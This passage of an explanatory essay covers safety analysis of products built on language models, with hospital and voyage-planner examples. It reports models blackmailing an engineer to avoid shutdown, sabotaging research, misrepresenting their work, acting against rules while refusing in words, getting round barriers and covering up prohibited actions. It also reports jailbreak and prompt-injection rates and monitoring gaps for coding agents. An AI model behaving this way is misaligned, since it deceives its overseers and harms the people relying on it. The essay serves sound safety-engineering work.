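| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection while browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
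| Claude Opus 5 | General prompt injection test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The figures for cyber jailbreaks count requests that the model itself failed to refuse. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers, which may stop some of these requests.

Most of these rates are still far above one in a million. Even 0.05 percent is one in 2,000, which is 500 times too high. Claude Opus 5 had no failures, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish a very low rate. If the scenarios were independent trials, a model that fails 2.3 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all of them. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

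However, an engineer's target covers all the hours or operations in which a system runs, while a jailbreak rate covers only the times when somebody attacks it. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. A jailbreak rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. VentureBeat reports that attacks in coding environments on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

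That is why McDermid and colleagues say that only the context of use can show whether such rates are acceptable. A 3.77 percent success rate for hidden commands might hardly matter in a ship's voyage planner that reads only official charts, because an attacker would first have to tamper with the charts. It would matter a great deal if the same model sorted a company's incoming email and could make payments, since a criminal could send it a thousand messages. A nurse has no reason to jailbreak the dosing tool, so the most important rate there is how often the model gets a dose wrong when people use it in good faith, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure.

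### Where general-purpose models strain the method

Classical risk assessment works best when analysts can predict how a system will fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, consider it a poor fit for language models unless it is substantially adapted. These models operate in open-ended environments, their decision process is hard to inspect, and their answers can hide their mistakes.

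Analysts can start from *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), which describes fifteen ways applications built on language models go wrong, including calling the wrong tool and changing behaviour between versions. But a list of failure modes doesn't supply the probabilities for a fault tree. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that there is little data on real failures of AI agents, partly because organisations rarely publicise these failures for fear of harming their reputations.

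A hospital could collect some of the missing data itself. If its model made one tenfold error in a thousand orders, a review of 10,000 orders should find about ten. But if the supplier replaced the model after a few months, as Google did with the one behind the Spot inspection service, the hospital would have to repeat the review.

It would also have to repeat much of the hazard analysis, most of which people do by hand. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as time-consuming and heavily dependent on experts, even in radiotherapy, where it is well established. McDermid and colleagues call manual analysis "intractable" at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI. They propose using tools to inject simulated faults into models, and perhaps AI to search for the faults.

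Engineers can also narrow the model's task. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent that only manages a calendar, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for one that might do anything. The hospital could likewise restrict its tool to forty common drugs for adults. The hospital would lose some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive, but its engineers could check the whole list.

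### What hazard analysis has found so far

Much recent work on language-model systems uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for harm caused by interactions between the parts of a system. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. They then ask how each command could cause harm, for example by being wrong, late or missing.

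Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to the calendar agent and arrived at two requirements. The agent's emails must not include private information without the user's permission, and everyone attending an event must be told promptly when it changes. They turned these into rules that separate software would enforce whenever the agent tries to use a tool, so that safety does not depend on the model following them. In a simplified mathematical version of the system, an automatic checker quickly found ways for private data to leak when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. This is a stronger result than a low failure rate, but it holds only for the simplified version, and only if the appointment has been correctly labelled as private. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

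In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside a frontier AI company, where the model developer is also the deployer. They decided against fault trees and failure modes analysis because people could gradually lose control of such an agent without any single component failing.

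They found some quite ordinary ways for that to happen. The company's monitoring software reviews the agent's work after each session, so a warning may arrive after colleagues have accepted the code. When the company upgrades the agent, the monitoring may still be set up for the previous model. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues also found that developers' published documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but no one with matching power to reduce it. Testing the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems.

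Carlucci and colleagues based the study's composite company on public documents, so they could not confirm that these problems occur in practice. They also declined to estimate how likely or severe each problem was, because the necessary operating data are not public. A developer could use their findings as a list of things to check, but could not conclude from them that its agent was safe enough to use.

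Language models can take over some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through STPA's checklist of ways a command can go wrong. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analyses and found hazards in the tools, such as a report being emailed before its errors are resolved. Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models to suggest scenarios, warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. It is much harder for an engineer to notice a hazard that the model left out than to delete a far-fetched one from its list.

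## Do safety findings about a model still hold once it is built into a product?

Safety findings about a model do not always hold once it is built into a product, because the system builder changes what the developer tested. For example, someone building a system for a hospital might fine-tune the model on medical questions, let it consult a ward's drug list and connect it to the software that programs the infusion pumps. The developer probably did not test the model with any of these changes. They could make it more capable than it appeared in testing, and alter what it refuses to do and how often it is right.

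### When the product can do more than the model

*Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), argues that testing models before release is becoming less effective on its own. More of AI's progress now comes from what the paper calls non-model gains, improvements that do not depend on a better base model. It divides these into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

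Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from doing more computation when it answers, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. It can help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. Researchers got Qwen3-4B, a small model, to perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini by having it repeatedly combine its own attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 and run them where their developers can't monitor them.

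Systems gain comes from the software around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or several copies working together. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. That result doesn't measure how much the tools added. Goemans and colleagues say that most products built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance capabilities, and this is probably true of the hospital's dosing tool. But anyone who does find a powerful setup can publish instructions for it, and others can copy it at little cost.

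Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite 2023 research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. They use this only to show that the effect could be large, because outsiders can hardly measure what a model would gain from data they aren't allowed to see.

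They also expect trouble from putting models into robots, where a hallucination can become a physical accident.

A good objection is that if the base model limits what any addition can achieve, testing and controlling the base model is still the best way to manage the risk. Big Sleep and other well-known agents did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the limit stays where it is, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability as widely available models improve. They want other measures, such as monitoring by cloud providers, to complement model testing, not replace it.

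The reply is weaker for the most capable systems, where the developer's own tests still matter most. Big Sleep is also weak evidence that developers get taken by surprise, because a model developer built it. The argument is stronger for older and smaller models. A developer that found one of these harmless at release cannot recall it when somebody publishes a better way of using it two years later. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers should ask what a particular kind of attacker could get out of a model with given resources and time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit.

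### What fine-tuning does to refusals

A builder can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when fine-tuning it, according to a 2023 paper cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). More recent experiments show how often this happens and how hard it is to predict.

The largest of them is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight downloadable chat models, using only harmless training data, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of these requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

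How fine-tuning affected refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Cao and colleagues used three sets of general or coding instructions and two sets of questions with definite answers, one on school maths and one from medical exams. A light form of fine-tuning on the instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions of seven of the eight models. The maths and medical questions mostly left refusals unchanged, though the maths questions weakened them in OLMo-2-13B. The table shows the light fine-tuning results for all eight models.

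| Model | Harmful requests it went along with before fine-tuning | Versions with weakened refusals | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
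| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

A hospital can't assume that fine-tuning on medical questions is safe, because experiments with similar training have produced conflicting results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a set of maths questions made it substantially less safe, while Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept refusing after training on the same set. Differences in the training or the safety test presumably explain the conflict. Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues trained three versions for every pairing of model and data, changing only the random seed, and the three differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A builder therefore has to test the version it intends to ship, since another version trained the same way may behave differently.

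Cao and colleagues also examined why the models refused less. They trained a simple detector to tell harmful from harmless requests from the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The detector worked almost perfectly on activity at the end of the request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests had become more similar to the activity for harmless ones. The models still encoded that a request was harmful but used that information less in deciding whether to refuse. This is mildly encouraging, because a builder would not have to teach the distinction again.

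*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data also degrades safety in models that process sound.

### What retrieval does

Retrieval often makes a model much more reliable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five fairly small downloadable models on ordinary factual questions. Without documents, the models answered 4 to 10 percent correctly. With documents that contained the answer, they got 82 to 92 percent right, but accuracy fell to 20 to 33 percent when distracting documents were included as well. A hospital with a well-kept drug list and one with a folder that mixes old and new versions could therefore get very different results from the same model.

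The effect on refusals is more surprising. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that models tended to be less safe with retrieval than without it, even though about 95 percent of the retrieved documents were harmless. To find out why, Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked 346 harmful questions under four conditions, using only Wikipedia documents. The table shows how often each model answered a harmful question correctly, so lower figures are better.

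| Model | No documents | A document with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Correct answers aren't always harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges rate the harm. The judges' ratings were lower but followed a similar pattern, except that Qwen gave more harmful answers with documents on the topic than with none, even though the documents lacked the answer. In one case, it refused a question when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they didn't contain the information and then answered from what it had learned in training.

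Unrelated documents made every model safer, partly because models declined harmful questions that the documents didn't cover. Phi, for example, declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because its documents were about gardening. A model that declines for that reason may well answer once somebody uploads a different document.

A hospital can't keep dangerous facts out of its documents either, since a drug reference that left out toxic doses would be useless. Two of the five models, Ministral and Qwen, gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when they had a document containing the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models, because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Larger models may do better, and their developers are in the best position to test this.

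### What tools do

Developers mostly test whether a model will write something harmful, but a model with tools can also do something harmful. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tried to trick six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, into misusing simulated tools in areas such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action. One queried clinical data and exported a document in a way the rules forbade, while telling the user that it had to follow data protection protocols.

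This happened 219 times even when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a builder gives a model, told the model to check that each action was authorised. The share of runs without a forbidden action differed between the best and worst wordings of the system prompt by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Builders write their own system prompts, so a developer's result with one prompt may be a poor guide to results with another.

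Newer models have since replaced these six, but the problem still existed in October 2026, at least in smaller and older models that people can download. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five such models matching requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe action when it had tools. Command R's low figure is not very reassuring, because the model used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every time it did, the action was unsafe.

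The matching was imperfect because the requests with tools named the tools to use. Even so, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do. Gupta and colleagues also tried strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal, but this stopped nearly all unsafe actions only when it also suppressed legitimate tool use or made the model's output worse.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

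Alignment training is meant to make a model behave well in general, so that nobody has to foresee every use. Whether it succeeds matters a lot to builders, because their products put the model in many situations that its developer never saw.

Anthropic found in 2025 that leading models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas required the model to use tools.

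Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on some 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with more of these examples. They then trained the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing a dilemma. This worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. So good behaviour can carry over from chat to tool use if the training teaches the reasons for it.

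A good score can also be misleading. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training. An outsider who saw only the blackmail scores would not have known this.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They suspect that the model was departing from the character it had learned in safety training. The effect may be smaller in newer models, but a builder that sells Claude as "WardMate" has a reason to repeat the behavioural tests under that name.

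*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. The researchers had Claude develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that Claude had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already know how to measure all ten faults, but Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging" in its summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

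Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of the company's models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. This assessment is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods carry over better than others and said that they could not rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations. A builder therefore shouldn't assume that a model will behave well in a new setting just because the developer saw it behave well in another.

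### When the surroundings lower the risk

A product can also be safer than its model. Gupta and colleagues found that adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe actions from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 and from 37 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocks forbidden actions, the models attempted those actions as often as before, but leaks of private information fell for all six.

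*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Anthropic's lower biology threshold is based on a similar concern. The developers' automated tests can't show whether models provide this help, because a model that knows the right procedure may still be unable to teach a beginner to carry it out in the lab.

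The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with no human teaching beyond safety training and an introduction to language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

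Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

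The organisers had picked these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores poorly predicted how much a beginner would gain. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

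The trial is not strong evidence that AI made no difference. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out the difficulty of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate tasks.

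The trial can't show what later models would do either. The planning exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 suggest that models have become much more useful to people who already have scientific training, but those exercises involved no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with additional tools such as laboratory automation. The trial found little benefit from using a model on a laptop in 2025, but it didn't test how much a beginner would gain from a product that combined a 2026 model with a pipetting robot.

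### What a builder can take from the developer's tests

Findings that a model is unsafe are more likely to hold in a product than findings that it is safe. If the developer has shown that a model can plan a cyber attack, a builder should assume that its product can too, unless something in the product prevents it. Known faults also tend to persist. An and colleagues found that much of the unsafe behaviour they saw without retrieval remained when retrieval was added, and that some new unsafe behaviour appeared.

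Safety comparisons between models carry over to products fairly well, but not well enough to approve a product. The models that were safest without retrieved documents were mostly the safest with them. However, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested without documents, and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A hospital could reasonably use the developers' results to choose two or three models, and then test those with its own drug list.

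Builders need to retest any finding that a model refuses something, answers accurately or cannot do harm. They should test the finished product, with the fine-tuning, system prompt, documents and tools that customers will get, and check what it does as well as what it says. They need to repeat these tests when the supplier updates the model. A hospital can concentrate on the failures that could hurt its patients and leave the weapons tests to the developer.

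Some safety findings can't be made until someone has chosen a use for the model. A developer can measure how often a model misreads a decimal point, but not how often a nurse on a busy ward will catch the mistake. What counts as bad behaviour can also depend on the use. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, a model failed if it opened patients' records, but a dosing tool that didn't open them could miss a patient's kidney results and recommend a fatal dose.

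## What must a model developer tell those who build on the model?

A model developer should tell builders how the model tends to go wrong, how often and under what conditions, so they can work out how each weakness would affect their product. Builders also need to know what the developer assumed about the model's use and what the developer's tests left out. Developers publish some of this in system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. But a system card mostly explains why the developer thought the model safe enough to release, while a builder has to decide whether it is safe enough for a particular product.

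### Deviation classes

McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream work should give downstream analysts "deviation classes", general ways in which a model departs from what people intended. They compare these to the physics of failure, the general processes that make things break. Metal fatigue, for example, can crack an aircraft wing or a bicycle frame, but knowing about it doesn't tell an engineer which part will crack or who will get hurt.

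One example is distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. A self-driving car trained on French roads would face such a shift in Germany. To find out whether the shift is dangerous, an analyst has to check which road signs differ, whether signs that look the same have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size. If German signs of some type were smaller, the car would recognise them later and have less room to brake. The developer of a general-purpose model can warn about the general mechanism of distributional shift, but only someone studying the car and its roads can find a specific failure, such as braking too late for one type of sign.

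Another example is reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what the score's designers wanted.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that researchers could derive these classes by refining the existing broad categories or, perhaps better, that developers could derive them from their own tests. They admit that the idea is speculative, partly because it is often unclear what a general-purpose model is deviating from. The classes therefore become useful only once a builder has said fairly precisely what its product should do.

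Real incidents can show which classes of failure deserve attention first. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in language-model applications, found that misinformation and fabrication made up more than a third of incidents, and concluded that the models' own limitations were a bigger risk to deployers than attacks or faulty implementation. The collection misses errors that nobody noticed, and models have improved since, but its findings are a good reason for developers to report how often their models make things up.

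### A hazard study of a voyage planner

McDermid and colleagues would connect the two levels through HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes HAZOP as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment, or stop it working efficiently. The method comes from industries such as chemicals, where analysts apply prompts called guidewords to each flow through the plant. McDermid and colleagues list four:

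- Omission: something doesn't arrive when it should.
- Commission: something arrives when it shouldn't.
- Too much: there is too much flow or pressure, for example.
- Other than: the wrong thing arrives, such as the wrong chemical.

Engineers have since adapted HAZOP to software and to the vision systems of self-driving cars. For a language model, the flow can be information.

The York paper gives a voyage planner as an example but does not analyse it. Suppose the planner reads charts, weather forecasts and navigational warnings, then produces a route with a speed for each leg, and conventional software follows that plan. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) identifies two challenges in using language models for navigation: feeding in many kinds of data and ensuring that the advice complies with navigation rules. The table applies the four guidewords to the finished plan. Its details are illustrative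 and don't come from a real ship.

| Guideword and deviation | Model weakness | Effect at sea | Control | Evidence needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the plan ignores a warning about a new wreck | Missing details in long documents | The ship hits the wreck | Separate software compares the route with every current warning | How often the model misses a fact, by length of document |
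| Commission: the plan uses a channel that doesn't exist | Hallucination | The ship runs aground | Separate software rejects any leg that is too shallow on the official chart | How often the model invents facts, and how often it admits not knowing |
| Too much: the planned speed is too high for shallow water | Reward hacking, after fine-tuning that rewarded early arrival | The ship sinks lower as it speeds up and touches the bottom | A speed limit for each depth, which the model can't change | Cases in which the model gained a high score by unintended means |
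| Other than: the ship passes a buoy on the wrong side | Distributional shift between European and American waters | The ship leaves the channel and runs aground | The builder tests each region and blocks the others | Which regions the training data and tests cover |

The buoy example works because, for a ship coming in from the sea, a red buoy marks the left side of the channel in Europe and the right side in the Americas. A model trained mostly on European material could therefore plan a route into New York that looks sensible but passes the buoys on the wrong side.

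An error rate from the developer can change the builder's design. Suppose the model misses one fact in 500 when it reads a document as long as a typical set of warnings. If each plan depends on 40 warnings and the misses are independent, about 8 percent of plans would miss at least one warning (1 − (499/500)⁴⁰). Many of the missed warnings wouldn't matter to the route, but the builder would know that it needed the separate check. Without the developer's figure, the builder would have to test the model on about 5,000 facts to see ten misses.

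Some controls can also be trained into the model. *Towards Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory and Destination Forecasting with Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models that learned to forecast ships' routes under hard constraints, including a requirement that the routes be physically possible. A builder would still want separate software to enforce the limits, because training makes a bad route less likely but doesn't rule it out.

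Builders have good reasons to specialise a model in this way. *Llamarine* (2025) reports that a model trained on maritime texts outperformed general-purpose and commercial models at planning routes, assessing risks and complying with maritime rules. Those general-purpose models are now old. A builder still has to recheck the developer's figures after specialising a newer one.

### Could a model come with its own safety analysis?

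Carmakers buy parts from suppliers that may not know which car a part will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, therefore allows a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about how the part will be used, analyses its safety on that basis, and hands over the assumptions with the part. The carmaker must check that those assumptions hold for its car. For instance, a motor supplier might assume that another device will cut the power if the motor overheats. If the car has no such device, the carmaker can't rely on the supplier's analysis.

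McDermid and colleagues have found this hard to do in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could be arranged in a car in several ways. The car could have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear, either one on the axle or one for each wheel. The arrangement matters because a car that loses its only motor will slow down, while a car that loses the motor on one wheel may pull to the side. Analysing all the possibilities was more complex than analysing an actual car.

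A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so no developer could analyse them all. But McDermid and colleagues see a similarity between a safety element out of context and an evaluation, since both examine something before its use is known. The main thing evaluations lack is a list of assumptions for the integrator to check.

A developer could supply such a list for a limited kind of task. It might give error rates for reading English documents of up to 100 pages, assuming that other software checks every answer before anything acts on it. The voyage planner's builder could then see whether the planner's warnings fit within 100 pages and whether its checks were good enough. Terms of use don't give builders this information. For example, Google bars its robotics model from safety-critical work, but that doesn't tell builders what would have to be true for the model to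 be safe.

The developer should also break down the error rates by situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) criticise the common practice of giving a machine-learning component a single probability of failure, because its performance usually depends heavily on context. Their method divides the conditions of use into situations and, for each situation, gives each component assumptions and a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers update these with data from real use and combine them with estimates of how often each situation occurs.

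Here is the calculation for an invented voyage planner used by a company that rarely sails in ice.

| Situation | Share of plans | Chance of a serious error | Errors per 100,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
| Near the coast | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Ice | 1% | 1 in 20 | 50 |

The overall rate is 68 errors per 100,000 plans, and nearly three quarters of those errors happen in ice. A company in the northern Baltic that sailed in ice for 30 percent of its plans would have at least 1,500 errors per 100,000 plans with the same model, over twenty times as many. It could not have known this if the developer or builder had published only the overall rate. However, the method needs data from use, which a new product won't have.

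### What a recent system card provides

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September and updated on three later dates that month, is a detailed example. The table compares it with what the voyage planner's analyst needs.

| What the analyst needs | What the card provides | What the analyst still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Whether the safeguards were on, and often how much reasoning the model did | How the model performs with charts, tides and navigational warnings |
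| Error rates | Results for many faults, mostly on deliberately difficult cases | How often the faults occur in ordinary work |
| Known weaknesses | Several, such as trying to get around barriers in 19% of runs of one test | Whether the planner would do this if it couldn't open a chart |
| Assumptions of use | Some results with and without instructions that OpenAI gives the model | Which of those instructions the planner needs |
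| Limits of the tests | Clear warnings about what the results don't prove | Whether the results hold after fine-tuning |

The card is strongest on the limits of its tests. In one test, Astra could have cheated on very hard hacking problems by attacking the test equipment, but it never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary in real use. The company expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publication, and later corrected health results that were wrong because of a misconfigured test. Builders can find out about such corrections from the card's change log.

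The error rates are less useful to the analyst. OpenAI measured hallucination on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and says the rates should be much higher than in normal use. It doesn't say how much higher, so the analyst can't put these rates into a fault tree. Many other results compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks about four times as often as Astra. Such comparisons don't show whether either model is good enough to plan a voyage.

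Two of the tests come close to providing deviation classes. In one, OpenAI measured how often the model failed to mention that a search tool it needed wasn't working. Sol's failure rate was about ten times Astra's. A voyage planner with the same fault could produce a route without saying that the weather service was down. The other is the test of barriers in the table, in which the model met obstacles such as "access denied" errors. A planner that behaved the same way might use an old chart from somewhere else when it couldn't open the official one. OpenAI ran this test without the outside controls that might have stopped the model, and most of the situations were low-stakes.

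Some results also depend on instructions that a builder might not think to include. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. If the card listed the policy as a condition of the lower rate, the policy would work much like an assumption in a carmaker's parts analysis.

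On training data, the card says little more than that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, which doesn't help the analyst with the buoys. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives a little more detail, describing a mix of internet material, other datasets and text generated by models. It also gives a cutoff date of June 2026, so the analyst knows that the model can't have learned about any later wreck or rule change from its training data. The card also reports that, when asked factual questions it must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The overall scores are almost the same, but a planner that stops and requests help is safer than one that guesses, so a ship's operator might well prefer the older model.

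Goemans and colleagues say that developers can help those who build advanced systems by publishing detailed model cards and explaining the purpose and limits of their tests. OpenAI has done much of this for Astra. But builders have to keep reading new cards, because OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the Astra card.

### Particular risks

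Some dangers don't fit into a table of deviations. Aircraft engineers use the term "particular risks" for failures with far-reaching consequences, such as an engine that breaks apart and throws out debris. As McDermid and colleagues explain, the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines, and the aircraft loses some of its thrust. An analysis of each system separately could miss this combined damage, because the systems are connected only by being in the path of the debris.

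McDermid and colleagues suggest treating the theft of a model's weights as a particular risk. HAZOP would probably not identify it, because the voyage planner would keep producing the same plans after a theft. But a thief with a copy could practise attacks on it for months without the developer noticing, then use the best one against every ship whose planner relied on that model. The same attack might also work on port scheduling systems or a shipping company's email system that used the same model.

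*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* points out that traditional hazard analysis is limited by the boundaries analysts draw around a system in advance. The model's weights are on the developer's computers, outside any boundary a shipping company would normally draw. The shipping company can still prepare for a theft of the weights by listing everything it runs on that model and deciding how it would operate without the model, but this helps only if the developer tells customers promptly about a theft. OpenAI says in its card that it encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them. This is useful, but it doesn't tell builders how likely a theft is or how soon they would hear of one.

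McDermid and colleagues say that analysts still need systematic methods for exploring these wider effects and will probably need automated tools because the systems are complex.

### How much should developers disclose?

Developers keep much about their models secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Competitors could use such details to copy a model that was very expensive to develop. Attackers could also use a full account of a model's weaknesses to plan attacks.

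Most of what the voyage planner's analyst needs is not in that list. Knowing how often the model misses facts in long documents would help the analyst judge whether a ship will run aground, while knowing the model's size and architecture wouldn't. A competitor could learn little from that error rate about how to build the model, and could measure it anyway if the developer sells access.

Training data are a harder case, because the analyst has a use for them and the developer has a strong reason to keep them private. Instead of sharing the data, the developer could answer narrow questions, such as whether they include American as well as European buoyage rules. The builder could also test the model on a few hundred buoy problems from each region. The results would be better evidence than a list of documents, since a model can misapply a rule that was in its training data. But a builder can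 only test for differences it has thought of, and a summary of what the data cover might reveal others.

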